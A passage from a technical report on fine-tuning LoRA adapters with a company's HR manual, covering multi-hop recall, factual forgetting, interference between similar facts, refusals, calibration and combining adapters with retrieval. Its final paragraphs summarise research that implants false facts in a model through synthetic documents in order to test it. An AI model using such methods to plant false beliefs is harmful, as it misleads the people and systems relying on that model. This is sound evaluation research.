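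The same study found two cases in which models did combine facts without writing out the steps. In the first, both facts had appeared in the same training document, in logical order. Training then links the supervisor directly to the 28 days, so the model may not be taking two steps. In the second, one of the facts came from pretraining. After learning which programming language an invented person preferred, Llama 3 8B answered about 20% of questions about that language, such as who created it and when it was released. It could answer only about 65% of those questions when asked about the language directly. Pretrained facts may be easier to retrieve because, as Hochman and colleagues found, models often have a backup pathway for recalling them in later layers.

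### Following through on a change

Suppose the firm moves its payroll team from London to Dublin and updates the manual. An employee asks whether payroll will be open on 17 March, a public holiday in Ireland. The manual doesn't mention the holiday, so the model must combine the team's new location with what it learned about Irish holidays in pretraining.

Zhou and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Llama 3 8B using MQuAKE, a set of questions whose answers depend on edited facts. The unedited model scored 29.2. The method Meng and colleagues used to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris reached 42.0, and ordinary fine-tuning reached 71.7. Zhou and colleagues attribute fine-tuning's lead to training on whole sentences instead of only the new answer. Its score can't be compared directly with Balesni and colleagues' 20%, because the two tests differ too much and the unedited model already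 scored 29.2.

Sometimes a model also needs to infer a rule that the manual never gives. For example, the manual might assign Calendar B to the Paris and Madrid offices and Calendar D to Tokyo and Seoul. To choose a calendar for a new Munich office, the model would have to infer that the calendar depends on the continent. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, studied this kind of inference in eleven open models with 2 to 27 billion weights. They took a relation the models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and gave every answer an arbitrary label (Europe became "crab"). They fully fine-tuned each model on the labels of some places, then tested it on the rest.

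Models did this well for some relations and badly for others, and being able to recall the original relation wasn't enough. The best predictor of success was how easily a simple linear classifier could read the original answer from the model's internal vector for the name. Across 70 relations, this measure's correlation with success was 0.87 to 0.92 in every model, and it stayed at 0.70 or above after the researchers controlled for how well the model recalled the relation and three other factors. Mehri and Schütze call facts that a model can state but can't build on "inert". For example, a firm's model could correctly state where Munich is and still assign it the wrong calendar.

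### Fine-tuning against the prompt and retrieval

Most of these failures disappear when the facts are in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset with putting the dataset in the prompt. For the largest datasets, they included only one document in eight in the prompt because long prompts caused interference.

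With the dataset in its prompt, the model answered reversed questions about Berglund and colleagues' celebrities almost perfectly. The fine-tuned model scored near zero because it always chose names that had been the answers in training. Prompting also did clearly better on simple syllogisms, such as inferring that all troff are yomp from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". The gap was smaller on a larger dataset of 2,200 articles about an invented hierarchy of animals and objects. Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals in this dataset, perhaps because related facts in other articles pointed to the same answer. Both methods had difficulty with questions about a category when the training data gave only its parent category.

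The study used a single model and mostly nonsense words, which may have made the prompt harder to use. Retrieval also has to find the right passages first, and may return the rule on grades without the one on allowances.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, included that step. They wrote over 10,000 multiple-choice questions with four options from Wikipedia articles about events in 2024, after the three models' training data ended. Percentages correct were:

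| Model | Untrained | Continued pretraining | Retrieval | Trained on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 81.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama 2 7B instruct | 32.6 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 88.4 |

Continued pretraining on the articles barely helped, but Yang and colleagues used settings that were unlikely to work well. Their rank-16 adapters covered only two attention matrices, and their learning rate of 0.00001 was a hundredth of the best LoRA rate in Baseten's tests.

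The last column is even harder to interpret. Those models used an added classification layer to pick an option instead of writing an answer. A second model had written their training questions from the same short passages as the test questions, so the two sets probably overlapped in content. The same training also raised accuracy by more than 40 points on held-out questions from an older school-science benchmark, so part of the gain may come from learning what correct options tend to look like. Each question came from a single 200-token passage, so the results have little bearing on the supervisor's problem, where the two rules are in different places. The study gives good evidence that retrieval beats a weak adapter on recent facts, but it doesn't give good evidence that training on questions beats retrieval.

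### What more training text repairs

Lampinen and colleagues address this by having a model draw conclusions while the text is in its prompt, then training on those conclusions. One instruction asks the model to rephrase and reverse each sentence. Another gives it the whole dataset along with one document and asks for everything that follows from that document. Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset did about as well as putting the text in the prompt on the celebrity test, and better on many of the others. The firm could have a model read the whole manual and write out, for training, that warehouse supervisors get 28 days of leave, that payroll closes on 17 March, and that people on parental leave are the ones who can keep everything.

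Adding reversed and combined versions of the facts to the training data fixes the model's failures on reversed questions, and on combinations that a person or model thought to write down. A manual with 1,000 rules has about 500,000 pairs of rules. Most pairs are unrelated, but no generating model will find every related pair, and employees will also ask questions that require three rules.

For the remaining combinations, the best available fix is to let the model write out its reasoning before it answers. This is slower and works only if the model can recall each rule from the text so far. Small models trained in the ordinary way are still unreliable at combining facts without writing out the steps. In a later part of Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* series, released in 2026, Allen-Zhu tested models with up to 8 billion weights on a puzzle. The prompt supplied all the facts,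 which were three people's birth years and three statements like "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The best models gave Bob's birth year correctly about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of that advantage. These were base models, and Balesni and colleagues saw signs that larger models are better at combining pretrained facts, though GPT-4o still failed to combine two newly trained ones.

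Special training can narrow the gap between answering with and without written reasoning. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trains a model's intermediate reasoning directly. On two-hop questions whose facts were in the fine-tuning data, this method came close to matching written reasoning and beat other methods without written reasoning by more than 20%. But it changes how the model works, which is a much bigger project than training an adapter on a manual.

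Writing out the consequences also makes updates harder. If grade 4 staff get 30 days in next year's edition, the firm has to find every generated sentence with the old figure of 28 before it trains the new adapter, including the ones about warehouse supervisors that never mention a grade.

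## How learning new facts damages old ones

Employees will ask the firm's model about things the manual doesn't cover, such as what the law says about public holidays or which country a client's town is in. If the model answered such questions correctly before adapter training but gets them wrong afterwards, this is called factual forgetting. To measure it, researchers first have to establish which facts the model knew beforehand.

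### Known and unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) developed a method that many later studies use. They took questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata, and asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, each question with ten different prompts. Each prompt began with four other questions and their answers. For each prompt, they recorded one greedy answer, generated by choosing the most likely token at every step, and 16 answers generated with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers to sort each fact into one of four categories, a scheme they call SliCK.

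| Category | Greedy answers | Answers with randomness | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Any | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Any | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on closed-book questions, varying the proportion of unknown facts while keeping the number of examples the same. The test questions covered other facts, which the model could know only from pretraining, so falling test accuracy meant that it was getting worse at recalling facts it already knew.

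The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and it fell as the model learned the rest. A simple formula explained 86% of the variation:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

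If half the training examples contain facts the model doesn't know, learning them all should lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. With such a training set, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes. Both figures are low because the test set also contained facts the model had never known. When the training set consisted entirely of unknown facts, accuracy on the highly known facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

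The damage also spread to kinds of question that never appeared in training. For example, learning the location of an obscure place could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Each unknown example reduced performance on these questions a little over a third as much as on the kinds of question used in training.

Stopping training at the peak avoided most of this damage, and so did removing the unknown facts from the training set. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) treats several such methods as approximations of one idea, training a model only on what it already knows. That suits a company teaching a format or a tone, but not one that wants the model to learn the unknown facts.

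### What a rank-1 adapter gains and loses

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test with LoRA in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*. They wrote 21,036 questions from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and sorted them with a three-category version of SliCK. They trained rank-1 adapters on the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 1 to 3,000 unknown facts and ten passes through the data. Some training sets also included one or ten known facts, or paraphrases, for every new fact. After training, they sorted all the questions again to see which facts had moved up or down a category.

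| New facts | Added per new fact | New facts learned | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nothing | 100% | 2.1% | 24.5% |
| 100 | Nothing | 98% | 6.7% | 17.2% |
| 500 | Nothing | 100% | 9.6% | 19.5% |
| 3,000 | Nothing | 98% | 22.2% | 23.5% |
| 3,000 | 1 known fact | 92% | 22.9% | 20.2% |
| 3,000 | 10 known facts | 48% | 16.3% | 14.9% |
| 3,000 | 10 paraphrases | 99% | 21.3% | 25.3% |

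The adapters learned nearly everything, but in 28 of the 30 training sets more facts moved down than up. Gains exceeded losses only with 3,000 new facts and known facts mixed in. Even then, the test set included the 3,000 training questions, which made up 14% of it, so much of the gain was probably the trained facts themselves. Adding ten known facts per new one also slowed training so much that the adapter learned fewer than half of the new facts.

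Ten new facts did more damage than 500, so losses don't simply grow with the amount of new material. The balance between gains and losses may also depend on the model. In a smaller test with one new fact, Mistral 7B gained more than it lost.

Learning new facts also lowered scores on general benchmarks. Scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, declined as the adapters learned more facts, although adding paraphrases limited the decline. Scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, dropped sharply when training included ten paraphrases or ten known facts per new fact. Paraphrases are still the best way to make facts usable, so the firm should test how much they damage the model's general knowledge.

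The adapters also refused to answer less often. The original model had refused about 15% of the questions, saying, for example, that it couldn't find any information. An adapter trained on one new fact refused about 4%, and those trained on ten or more refused almost none. Some of the adapters trained on ten facts gave the same answers to many different questions, including "Alençon", a town in France, which appeared 9,393 times.

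### Which layers do the damage, and whether LoRA limits it

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, separated the effect of learning new facts from the effect of fine-tuning itself. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and tested it on other highly known facts held out of training. Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first pass or two, as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it began to learn the unknown facts. When the researchers left the unknown facts out of training, accuracy stayed level.

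| What they trained | New facts learned | Untouched known facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| MLP layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | About 95% | 81.4% |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All weights, known facts only | None in training | 95.8% |

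Training only the attention layers protected the old facts because the model hardly learned any new ones. Similarly, when the researchers trained only some of the matrices in the MLP layers, the model learned 9% to 24% of the new facts and kept 88% to 92% of the old ones.

This supports the earlier suggestion that a firm wanting only a house style could adapt the attention layers alone. Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 15,000 general instructions and tested it on 229 facts it had known before. Its accuracy was 7.4 points below the best of any run after ordinary training, but only 0.9 points below after attention-only training. Attention-only training improved the model's ability to follow instructions, though less than ordinary training did.

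The evidence on larger models is less clear. According to an appendix, training a single attention matrix prevents forgetting but training the whole attention block doesn't, yet the table cited for this shows the whole block working well. Tan and colleagues' attention-only adapters could also memorise random data, so the firm shouldn't rely on this method to keep salaries out of an adapter.

LoRA's reputation for forgetting less rests largely on general reasoning tests like those Biderman and colleagues used. For facts, the advantage is small. In the table above, LoRA saved 3 to 5 of the 15 points, and the higher rank did slightly better. Kaplan and colleagues appear to have trained the adapters at the same learning rate as the full model, well below what LoRA usually needs. A higher rate might have done more damage.

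In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 4B facts about 200 invented authors. Across four tests of reasoning, general knowledge and following instructions, the model's scores fell by an average of 7.4 points with LoRA and 9.6 with full fine-tuning. On TruthfulQA, the drop was larger with LoRA, at 16.4 points against 13.9.

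Padmanabhan and colleagues found that rank-16 LoRA adapters often preserved more of a model's skills than full fine-tuning but usually learned less. After training on news-style passages, Qwen2.5 7B lost 4.8 points on an instruction-following test with LoRA and 14.9 with full fine-tuning. On questions about the passages, the adapter scored 35.6% and the fully trained model 40.9%. If learning new facts causes the damage, an adapter that learns fewer should forget less. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports that on Gemma-3-1B, adapters of sufficient rank matched or slightly beat full training on questions from both before and after the model's training cut-off. Very low ranks did slightly worse on both, so restricting the rank didn't protect the older knowledge.

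### Why similar facts interfere

New facts might damage old ones for at least three reasons. The weights might be full, so that each new fact displaces an old one. Training might teach the model to answer whether or not it has the fact. Or new facts might interfere with old ones with similar internal vectors.

Kaplan and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish between these explanations. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B which country each of up to a million invented places was in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the weights were full, both kinds should do similar damage, and the damage should grow with the number of places. If a habit of answering were to blame, the two kinds should also do similar damage, because the training examples were equally unfamiliar.

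The model learned every new fact in both cases, but its accuracy on real places it had known fell by 39 points with a million name-like places and by about 4 with a million identifiers. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented ones or random labels made little difference, with losses of 38 to 41 points for name-like places and about 4 for identifiers.

The researchers also made names of intermediate similarity by replacing one or two tokens with random ones. Before any training, they measured how close the model's vectors for these names were to its vectors for real cities. They then taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind.

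| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Recombined names, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Recombined names, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence that interference causes most of the damage in this setting. Capacity was unlikely to matter. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so a million such choices take about 8 million bits, and the model has 1.5 billion weights. Kaplan and colleagues scored only questions whose answers the model had known, so their results can't show whether it also became readier to guess when it had no answer. Pletenev and colleagues found that refusals vanished, which suggests that fine-tuning also makes models readier to guess.

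A simple model of memory explains why similarity matters. Suppose the network stores each fact as a pair of vectors, a key k for the subject and a vector u for the answer, and adds the products ukᵀ together in one matrix W. The score of answer y for subject x is then uᵧᵀWkₓ, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. A training step on a new fact, with learning rate η, adds η(u_new − ū)k_newᵀ to W, where ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. For an old fact, this changes the score of answer y by

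η × [uᵧ · (u_new − ū)] × [k_new · k_old]

The last factor is how much the new subject's key overlaps with the old subject's key. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Milan in proportion to the overlap between Bergadena's key and Milan's. Once "Greece" overtakes "Italy", the model places Milan in the wrong country. Using a random identifier instead of Bergadena produces an equally strong update, but the identifier's key overlaps less with Milan's, so the score of "Greece" for Milan rises less.

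The pushes from many new facts partly cancel out. Their typical combined size grows with the square root of the number of facts and in proportion to the typical overlap, so halving the overlap would let the model learn four times as many facts for the same damage. On this account, the model should also lose its least secure facts first. In a further test, accuracy fell by about 21 points on maybe-known facts and by 13 on highly known ones. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as a qualitative guide to which facts are at greater risk, not a way to predict exact losses.

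Recombined names share pieces of text with real names, so the experiment can't separate the effect of similar meaning from that of similar wording. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* and found that wording mattered more. They gave invented people a birth year, a death year, a major and a university, and first taught Qwen2.5 1.5B about some of them so that those facts counted as known. When they later trained it on reasoning questions about unknown people, accuracy on the same task fell by 25.6%. On questions with similar wording, it fell by 18.8% if the meaning was the same and 16.6% if it was different. On questions with different wording, it fell by 6.7% and 5.9% respectively.

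They also trained the model on direct questions in which one type of fact, such as a person's university, was always unknown and the other three types were known. Accuracy on known people's universities fell by more than half, and accuracy on the other types and on questions from Wikidata fell less. Even a small amount of a wholly unfamiliar type did serious damage, but keeping some known examples of that type reduced the damage. So the proportion of new facts within a type seems to matter more than the proportion in the whole training set. As the unknown share rose, the model also gave less attention to the person's name, the part of the question that identifies the answer.

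The firm's manual is close to the worst case because the model knows none of its carry-over rules, yet they resemble other employers' rules and the law on leave. After training, the model might well answer a question about statutory leave with the firm's five days. Naming the firm and the policy in every training sentence might reduce the overlap, but neither study tested that. A before-and-after test should include questions about employment law that use the manual's vocabulary, as well as a sample of general knowledge questions.

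### Ways to protect old answers

Self-distillation, the method that cut Kaplan and colleagues' losses from about 15 points to 2, penalises the model for changing its predictions too much. The researchers first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the question format. They froze a copy of it as the teacher and went on training the original, the student, on known and unknown facts together with the loss

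L = L_task + λ · L_distill

L_distill = average over token positions j of τ² · KL( softmax(tⱼ/τ) ‖ softmax(sⱼ/τ) )

L_task is the usual next-token loss. At each position, tⱼ and sⱼ are the teacher's and student's scores for every possible next token, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and τ controls how much weight goes to the most likely tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5. A larger λ protected more old facts but slowed the learning of new ones.

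The penalty also hinders learning new answers, but the model still learned 93.4% of them. Matching only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position worked as well as matching the whole vocabulary, while matching 76 random tokens didn't help. Penalising changes to the weights helped little. The method also worked on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which kept about 95% of their untouched facts with self-distillation and 85–86% without it.

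These experiments used full fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues tested LoRA as an alternative to self-distillation and did not combine the two. The formula would also allow self-distillation with an adapter, which would need little extra memory because the teacher could be a second small adapter on the same frozen model. The firm would still have to run the teacher on the training text.

The last section introduced Padmanabhan and colleagues' method, DiSC, in which the model has to match a teacher that has also read the preceding text. For a document made of sentences s₁, s₂ and so on, it picks several sentences and minimises the average of

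KL( P_teacher(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁) ‖ P_student(sᵢ) )

Kaplan and colleagues use distillation to limit changes to the model while ordinary training teaches it the facts, but DiSC relies on distillation for both.

On the news-style passages, ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on new facts from 15.5% to 40.9%, but lowered its score on hard mathematics problems from 49.9% to 24.5%. DiSC scored 44.2% on the new facts and 44.3% on mathematics. Part of this gap comes from the learning rate, since ordinary fine-tuning at a lower rate scored 36.3% on the new facts and 45.2% on mathematics. At similar forgetting, DiSC's advantage was therefore about eight points on new facts. However, these tests mostly measure skills, and DiSC may not protect individual facts as well as self-distillation does.

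Prashant and colleagues leave the loss alone and change the learning rate. They prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the forgetting in one training step is at most roughly proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current loss. Their schedule, FINCH, therefore sets the learning rate at step i to

ηᵢ = min( η_base / √(L̄ᵢ + ε), η_max )

where L̄ᵢ is a running average of the loss, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and η_max is a cap. At a loss of 4 the rate is half of η_base, and at a loss of 0.25 it is twice η_base unless it hits the cap. Most schedules use a high rate early on, when unfamiliar facts produce the highest loss.

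On questions about invented authors, Qwen3 4B answered 83.3% correctly after training with FINCH and 83.5% after ordinary training. Its TruthfulQA score fell by 2.6 points with FINCH and 13.9 with ordinary training, and FINCH didn't lower its average on the four general tests. But the author questions were multiple-choice, and the model scored 53.5% on them before training, so many answers must have been guessable. FINCH is easy to try because it needs no teacher or extra data. Prashant and colleagues used it with full fine-tuning, so the firm would have to find new values of η_base and η_max for an adapter.

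Dang and colleagues' remedy, KnownPatch, is simpler still. They trained a model on unknown facts first, then on a final batch of known ones. When known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy on the known test questions came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in throughout training worked less well. The remedy also helped with types of fact that the final batch didn't cover. The firm could finish its training with questions about public employment law that the model already answers correctly, but it would then need to check that the model still recalls the manual.

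### Adding rules one at a time

A company whose rules change throughout the year might train each change into its model as it comes. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on Qwen3 4B in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They taught the model 20 invented facts, training a new rank-16 adapter for each one and merging it into the weights before starting the next. When they taught each fact as the same sentence in two fixed formats, the model could answer only 1% of questions about the first 19 facts after learning the last. With 24 varied examples per fact, it could answer 46%.

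In another experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more. When the later facts came as repeated statements, the model kept 8–9% accuracy on the original fact, regardless of how the researchers had taught it. When the later facts came with varied examples, it kept 44–48%. A single correction trained as one repeated sentence could therefore wipe out rules that the firm had trained carefully.

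Distillation was less effective for O'Neill and colleagues than for Kaplan and colleagues. O'Neill's team trained a student to match a teacher that had the new fact in its prompt, without giving the student the written answers. The three versions they tried kept between 13% and 31% accuracy on earlier facts. They also tried to push each new adapter's input directions away from those of earlier adapters. This cut the already very small overlap by more than half, but accuracy on the harder questions about earlier facts was only 46.7%, compared with 44.4% without the change. This result is consistent with the interference account, which concerns similar subjects rather than similar adapters.

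Some of the lost facts were still in the weights. O'Neill and colleagues found that, for facts on which the model failed every question after the repeated-statement training, typically 69% of the rise in log-probability that training had produced was still there. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) similarly reports that, after fine-tuning on medical questions, models could still pick out pretrained facts from a list of answers but failed to produce them on their own. Some apparent errors were wordy or badly formatted answers that exact-match scoring marked wrong. A penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on ordinary unlabelled text recovered part of the loss.

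This doesn't help an employee who gets a wrong answer, but it affects how the firm should test its model. A multiple-choice test would miss much of the forgetting, so the firm should ask open questions and have a second model grade the answers.

### Refusals and confidence

Declining to answer is partly a learned behaviour, and fine-tuning can remove it. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning most damages the skills a model gained after pretraining, such as following instructions, so further training tends to move an instruct model back towards its base model. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) argues that a fine-tuned model can still recognise which questions it can't answer but stops saying so. Restoring a small set of neurons brought back much of its honesty without harming its performance on the new task. *InstructReplay* (2026) instead mixes assistant replies into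 factual fine-tuning to preserve the model's general behaviour.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to decline questions. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". After 50 passes through the data, the model answered 55.6% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Over the whole test, it got about 34% right and 21% wrong, and declined 44%. With the original answers left in, it got 38.8% right and 61.2% wrong, so the replacement cut wrong answers by about two-thirds and lowered the share of correct answers by about 4 percentage points.

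The firm can't relabel its own rules this way, because it wants the model to learn them. But it can add questions that the manual doesn't answer, such as whether an employee may sell unused leave, and train the model to say that the manual doesn't cover them. *Route to Remember* (2026), a study of AI agents that store memories in their weights, found that removing such examples from the training data cut the score for recognising unanswerable questions from about 88% to under 4% and raised the hallucination rate to about 60%.

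Refusals learned this way don't transfer well to every kind of error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors about subjects the model knows little about from errors based on real but misleading associations with the subject. A Llama model trained to refuse on the first kind refused 82% of new errors of that kind, but only 28% of the misleading-association errors. Even after training on misleading-association errors, the model refused only 33% of new ones. The firm's model will have many associations with annual leave, so refusal training is likely to be weakest on questions about it that fall just outside the manual.

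Asking the model how sure it is won't reliably catch these errors either. Prashant and colleagues had Qwen3 4B give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each TruthfulQA answer, then computed the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81 if wrong and 0.01 if right. After training on the invented authors, the score worsened by 14.7 points with full fine-tuning, 14.9 with LoRA and 9.1 with FINCH. If the firm planned to send every answer below 80% confidence to HR, it would have to reset that threshold after each round of training.

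## Using an adapter trained on the documents together with retrieval

The firm can train an adapter on the manual and keep the retriever, so the adapted model answers with passages from the manual in its prompt. If the retriever finds the right page, the adapter adds little. If the retriever misses it, the model may still recall the rule from its weights. But if the rule has changed since training, the retrieved passage will contradict what the model learned, and the firm needs the model to follow the passage.

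### Training on the base model, answering with the instruct model

Continued pretraining on an instruct model tends to damage its ability to follow instructions. Repeating the instruction training afterwards is expensive, and often impossible because the developer hasn't released the data. Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, propose a way round this. They train the adapter on the base model, which learned by next-token prediction in the first place, and then add the result to the instruct model:

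θ_final = θ_instruct + s · Δ

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, Δ is the change the adapter learned on the base model, and s is a strength between 0.25 and 1, chosen by testing on validation questions. The method assumes that the two models are similar enough for a change learned on one to work on the other.

The base and instruct models differ most in their token embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token. The base model has not learned useful embeddings for some tokens, such as the markers that open a user's turn. Bhushan and colleagues at IBM therefore swap in the instruct model's embeddings before training the adapter. In a test with Mistral 7B, this raised accuracy from 73.1% to 79.3% on questions for which retrieval had failed, and made no difference on the rest.

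The adapters have rank 16 and cover every linear layer. They are trained on the documents plus synthetic question-answer pairs with half as many words as the documents. RAFT and PA-RAG, two earlier methods that fine-tune the instruct model on synthetic questions, used about two and ten times as many words as the documents, respectively.

### When the retriever misses the passage

The main test used an IBM guide to automating its storage systems, about 15,000 words long. Each question came with the top five retrieved passages, and Bhushan and colleagues split the results by whether those passages contained the answer. When they did not, the Mistral instruct model answered 54.17% of questions correctly, RAFT 68.89%, PA-RAG 74.07% and DKL 79.26%.

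The instruct model scored 71.76% overall and 86.27% when retrieval succeeded. If p is the share of successes, then

86.27p + 54.17(1 − p) = 71.76

which gives p ≈ 0.55. The retriever failed on about 45% of the questions, so the adapter had an unusually large gap to fill. With a retriever that failed on only 5%, a gain of 25 points on the failures would add little more than one point overall.

The instruct model also answered 53.67% of the questions correctly closed-book, before any training on the guide, which is almost the same as its score when retrieval failed. The guide describes published software, so the model had probably seen much of that material in pretraining, but not the firm's manual.

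The jump from 54.17% to 79.26% also compares different sets of questions. The instruct model's three scores with retrieval match 305 of 425, 201 of 233 and 104 of 192 questions, and the test had 425 questions before Bhushan and colleagues removed badly formed ones. DKL's scores fit the cleaned set of 313, with 178 successes and 135 failures. Removing the bad questions probably helped DKL, but there is no way to tell by how much.

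The other comparisons don't have this problem. The table shows percent accuracy before and after DKL training. The second guide is about running Red Hat's OpenShift software on IBM mainframes. The QuALITY questions covered ten articles and had no answer options.

| Documents and model | Closed-book | Passage found | Passage missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage guide, Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4 → 72.2 | 83.7 → 89.9 | 45.9 → 67.4 |
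| Mainframe guide, Mistral 7B | 27.5 → 41.0 | 78.0 → 80.7 | 36.1 → 46.1 |
| Mainframe guide, Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 → 34.9 | 79.0 → 80.6 | 31.1 → 40.4 |
| QuALITY, Mistral 7B | 17.6 → 25.8 | 82.3 → 83.9 | 14.7 → 21.8 |
| QuALITY, Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 → 12.7 | 81.8 → 85.6 | 8.9 → 14.4 |

In every row, the gain on missed passages is within four points of the closed-book gain. When retrieval misses a passage, the adapter helps roughly to the extent that it has learned the documents, and it hadn't learned much from the less familiar texts. The firm's manual is more like QuALITY than like the storage guide in this respect. Training on hundreds of synthetic tokens per source token, as Han and colleagues did, would probably produce larger gains than these adapters showed, but it would give up DKL's main attraction, which is that it needs so little generated text.

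DKL isn't clearly the best method either. With Llama, PA-RAG did slightly better on the storage guide's missed passages (69.6% against 67.4%) and RAFT on the mainframe guide's (43.1% against 40.4%). Chat Vector, an older method that also trains on the base model but keeps the base embeddings, scored 71.1% closed-book with Llama on the storage guide, about a point below DKL. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on the base model.

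Bhushan and colleagues also tested whether the synthetic questions have to cover the whole text by writing questions only for chapters 1 to 3 of the storage guide. Compared with training on the text alone, adding these questions raised closed-book accuracy by 26.4 points on those chapters but by only 2.7 points on chapters 4 and 5. With retrieval, the gains were 8.0 and 5.3 points. They describe DKL as robust to partial coverage, which is fair for the retrieval scores, but closed-book recall improved very little on the chapters without questions.

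### When the retriever finds the passage

The adapter adds less with retrieval, from 1.6 to 6.2 points in the table. EntiGraph, which trains all of a model's weights on text about the links between entities, gives a similar result. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) combined it with a strong retriever that returned something from the right article for 99.63% of the QuALITY questions. Llama 3 8B scored 60.35% with retrieval alone and 62.60% with retrieval after EntiGraph training.

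Retrieval alone raised the untrained model's score by 20.9 points, and training alone raised it by 16.7. Together they raised it by 23.1, so most of what the training taught was already in the retrieved passages. Some of the remaining gain from training may come from questions where retrieval failed, because a passage from the right article counted as a success even if the answer was elsewhere in that article.

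A model better at reading the supplied text would have helped far more than training did. GPT-4 scored 86.09% when Yang put the whole correct article in its prompt. Llama saw only excerpts, so the comparison isn't like for like, but the gap between the two models is more than ten times what training added.

Training can also make a model worse at using a correct passage. On QuALITY, when the prompt included the correct passage, RAFT cut Mistral's accuracy from 82.3% to 68.0%, and PA-RAG cut it to 59.0%. Bhushan and colleagues traced this to unbalanced synthetic questions. One article discussed both short-term and long-term risks of AI, but most of the generated questions were about the short-term ones. When asked about long-term risks, the trained models often described short-term ones, even with the right paragraph in the prompt. The firm could cause the same problem by generating twenty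 questions about ordinary carry-over and one about parental leave.

### When the passage is newer than the adapter

Suppose the firm trained its adapter when the manual gave employees 30 days to file an expense claim, and the finance team has since cut this to 14. The search index picks up the new page overnight, but the adapter still produces 30. Bhushan and colleagues trained and tested on the same documents, so their results don't cover this case.

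The closest evidence on how firmly a trained-in fact holds comes from researchers who implant false facts in AI models to test the models under invented circumstances. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, compared two ways of doing this in Qwen3 8B. For each of 25 false facts, they trained a separate model on 10,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. They also trained a single model to accept any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They then asked the models about each fact, asked whether they were sure, and told them that authoritative sources disagreed.

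The models trained on documents about one fact kept asserting it more often than the model that had it in the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger also decoded the models' internal vectors into words and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared when a model processed a false fact it hadn't been trained on, but not when it repeated the false fact it had been trained on.

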